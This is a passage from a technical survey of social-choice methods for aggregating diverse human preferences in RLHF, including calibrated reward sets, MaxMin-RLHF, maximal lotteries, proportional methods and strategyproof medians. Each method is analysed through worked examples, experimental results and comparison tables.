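In the six-candidate example, the voters' own reward weights, (1, 4) with a share of two-thirds and (−1, 0) with a share of one-third, form a perfectly calibrated set. Both rewards rank c′ above c, as all three voters do. In any perfectly calibrated set, if every annotator prefers a to b, the rewards that rank a higher must hold the entire share, so every reward in the set satisfies PO. An approximately calibrated set has no such guarantee, because ε limits only the average error. PMC does not apply directly, because the set contains several rankings. With perfect calibration, however, for each pair, rewards with more than half of the total share agree with the majority.

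A small set of rewards is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and weight their rewards equally. For a pair where a fraction p of the population prefers a, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 rewards therefore achieves ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method trains one reward function at a time on the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones don't explain, then readjusts the share given to each function.

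They also want to exclude extreme rewards. They measure a reward's disagreement by how often it contradicts a random annotator on a random pair. In a set with ε = 0.0001, for example, at least three-quarters of the weight must be on rewards whose disagreement is at most five times the lowest possible level, plus 0.06. This guarantee is weak when annotators are divided. If even the best reward contradicts annotators 30% of the time, the limit is above 100%, so it excludes nothing.

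The experiments used sets of up to eight rewards built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three of the four datasets contained votes from several people on each pair, and the fourth used scores from models. On all four datasets, sets of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward that picks a winner for each pair.

That benchmark is easy to beat. If 63% of people prefer a, the best single reward has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.14. Two equally weighted rewards that disagree about the pair have an error of 0.13², or 0.02. A single BTL reward could also predict the 63% directly, as a probability. Several rewards add distinct viewpoints, each with a consistent ranking. Halpern and colleagues found that their rewards ranked new responses differently, but they did not train a separate language model on each one.

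A developer who did so could show users every model's answer, let each user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the shares. Developers could also offer people a choice by using the moments of the voter distribution to select a varied set of responses, as described earlier.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep a single model but change its objective. They fit a reward to each group of annotators, then train the model to maximise

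the lowest average reward of any group − a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The developer needs to know in advance only how many groups there are and which answers came from the same person. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward function that best fits their answers, refits each reward function to the people assigned to it, and repeats. While training the model, it finds the group that is currently worst off and updates the model in that group's favour.

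The max-min objective doesn't depend on the size of each group, so it fails PMC. Suppose response a gives a reward of 1 to 80% of people and 0 to the rest, while b gives everyone 0.5. The max-min rule picks b, although 80% prefer a.

The answer also depends on the constant term in each group's rewards, which we can't learn from comparisons. If we add 1 to the smaller group's rewards for both responses, nobody's preferences change, but a now gives the groups 1 and 1, while b gives them 0.5 and 1.5, so the rule picks a. With linear rewards, this constant depends on where the embedding's origin happens to be.

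PO holds with respect to the groups' rewards, because if every group's reward is higher for a than for b, moving probability from b to a makes every group better off. But each group's reward is a fitted BTL model. If that model is linear and the group's members disagree about other pairs, it can still reverse a preference that all annotators share.

*MaxMin-RLHF* also proves that, with linear rewards, a model trained on the pooled reward must fall short of a group's best model by an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. However, the max-min model is itself the best model for a single reward. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a post-processing method for mixing preferences, connects the max-min objective to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weight on the groups that are worst off. If the groups' rewards are linear, so is the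 sum, and MaxMin-RLHF amounts to a different way of choosing θ.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2. In their data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while the max-min model's reviews were both.

They then used a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators and judged the results. For one pair of groups, the table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original model.

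| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, ten times as many annotators from A | 55.1 | 45.1 |

The max-min model did better for group B without doing worse for group A. The row with equal groups is probably the fairer comparison, because the max-min rewards also appear to come from evenly mixed data. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The simulated annotators were also designed to fall into two clear groups.

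### Randomising when majorities cycle

As described earlier, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. If P(a ≻ b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, it solves

max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(a) · P(a ≻ b) · π′(b),

where π and π′ are probability distributions over responses. For a fixed prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for drift, the survey by Halpern and colleagues explains, the solution is a maximal lottery. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) traces this voting rule to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

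Suppose majorities form a cycle, so no response beats all the others. A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The maximal lottery reflects this by picking A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this lottery, each response wins half of its comparisons.

When one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the seven-candidate example, that response is a*, which no linear reward can rank first. Nash learning can choose a* because it works with probabilities of responses and needs no reward. It solves the problem of cycles but doesn't answer the majority objection, because the maximal lottery still gives a 51% majority its favourite response 100% of the time.

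Kim and colleagues report that maximal lotteries satisfy Pareto efficiency, a version of PO for lotteries. If everyone prefers a to b, the lottery is at least as likely to pick a as b. Maximal lotteries do not satisfy monotonicity, so a response can become less likely to be picked after someone moves it up in their ranking. When the majority preferences form a ranking, maximal lotteries pick its top response, as PMC requires, but they do not return a full ranking.

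Some annotators will be indifferent between two responses, and a forced choice doesn't record this. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Nash learning still finds the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random.

### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues address the majority objection by requiring each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who like it best. At α = 1, a response that 30% of people like best appears at least 30% of the time.

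No method can guarantee both this property and majority rule, which always picks the response that beats all others. If 51% prefer a and 49% prefer b, majority rule gives b no probability, so α would have to be zero.

Random dictatorship achieves α = 1, but pairwise vote shares do not contain enough information to implement it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* demonstrates this with two populations.

| | One third | One third | One third |
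|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Population 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, B, A |

In both populations, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C and two-thirds prefer B to C. But B is the favourite of a third of population 1 and of nobody in population 2. Pairwise calibrated rewards have the same ambiguity, because a set of reward functions that matches either population is perfectly calibrated for both.

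Although the vote shares do not reveal how many people like a response best, they do limit the number. Everyone whose favourite is B prefers it to A, so B's supporters cannot exceed the share who prefer B to A. For each response i, let uᵢ be its lowest vote share against any rival. The method sets

π(i) = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

In the example, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each response's probability is at least three-quarters of its supporters' share in both populations. With only two responses, the probabilities equal the supporters' shares, so a 51–49 split gives 51% and 49%.

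The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on vote shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. For 1,000 responses, this upper limit is 0.002.

Near-duplicates also distort the result. If we add an exact copy of b to the 51–49 example, the limits are 0.51 for a and 0.49 for each copy of b. The probability of a falls from 51% to 34%, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

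The method satisfies PO because a response that everyone ranks below some other response has a limit of zero. It fails PMC because a response's probability depends only on its worst pairwise result. For example, suppose y₃ beats y₁ by 70% to 30% and y₂ by 60% to 40%, while y₁ beats y₂ by 60% to 40%. The majority ranking is y₃, y₁, y₂, but y₂ has a limit of 0.4 and y₁ has a limit of 0.3, so the method gives y₂ more probability than y₁.

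A developer can move towards majority rule by multiplying each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ) before rescaling. A larger β favours the responses with the highest limits. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate below is the expected share of people who prefer the film the method picks to one chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
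| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, lowest β | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, highest β | 77.8% | 0 |

Proportionality therefore lowered the win rate substantially. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, using GPT-4.1 to produce answers for two groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed in the style they preferred, α rose from 0.38 with direct preference optimisation to 0.50 with the proportional method. When they differed in expertise, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. They attribute the weak effect partly to noise, because GPT-4.1 also had to classify the trained model's responses.

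### When annotators exaggerate

Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under several of these methods, as shown earlier for Borda. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) gives an example with linear rewards. Two annotators have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and responses a and b have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The developer adds the two weight vectors and picks the response that scores higher under the sum.

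| First annotator reports | Sum of weights | Total for a | Total for b | Choice | First annotator's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | a | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 2.25 | b | 0.75 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 |

Reporting (3, 0) exaggerates how much the first annotator cares. A developer could prevent this by scaling every vector to length one, but the annotator could still tell the other lie and pretend to dislike the feature that the second annotator wants. The scaled vectors then sum to about (0.71, 0.29), and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50, so the second annotator's utility falls from 0.5 to zero.

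MaxMin-RLHF has the same weakness. If the second annotator's weights are (½, ½), honest reports produce a, but the first annotator can again get b by reporting (1, −1). In the film experiment, groups that misreported their preferences raised the probability of their favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and less than 0.001 under the proportional method with β = 1. Kim and colleagues prove that under the fully proportional method, a group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, though this bound still allows a group with a 20% share to reach 60%.

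A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the highest total welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship. It also uses Gibbard's extension of the theorem to lotteries.

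Suppose that each of k annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and that they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. A dictatorship does badly here because it picks one annotator's favourite, which has a total welfare of about 1, when the shared second choice has a total of nearly k. Each response in this example has its own feature, so all rankings are possible.

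Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its responses independently, within fixed limits. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a parameter vector to each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it scores each policy by its worst result over the plausible vectors.

If the developer knew the reported vectors exactly, the method would push each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median weight. An annotator who wants more of a feature gains nothing by overstating their weight, since the median depends only on which side of it their weight falls. With n comparisons per annotator, the gain from lying is at most on the order of √(d/n) times a factor that measures how well the comparisons cover the possible policies.

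The assumption removes most of the conflict between features. It would require, for example, that a response can become more detailed without becoming longer. The majority objection also applies to medians, feature by feature. Suppose that a third of annotators have weights (3, −1, −1), a third have (−1, 3, −1) and a third have (−1, −1, 3), and that each feature can range from −1 to 1. For each feature, two-thirds of annotators want less of it, so the medians are (−1, −1, −1) and the method sets every feature to −1. This gives every annotator a utility of −1, whereas setting every feature to 1 would give each of them 1. Everyone prefers the second response, so the method violates both PO and PMC.

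Adding more annotators in the same proportions does not help. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the method approaches the highest total welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but their proof treats the median as converging to the mean. In this population, the mean weight on each feature is ⅓ and the median stays at −1. The result therefore needs another condition, such as a symmetric distribution of preferences.

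The table compares the methods' requirements and guarantees. For methods that return probabilities, PO means that a response is at least as likely as any response that everyone considers worse, assuming no penalty for drift.

| Method | Needs to link answers from the same person | Assumes linear rewards | PO | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | No | No | Holds for each reward if calibration is perfect | Returns several rankings |
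| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes | No, except in the theorem on single rewards | Holds for the groups' fitted rewards | Fails |
| Nash learning | No | No | Holds | Agrees on first place only |
| Proportional method | No | No | Holds | Fails |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |
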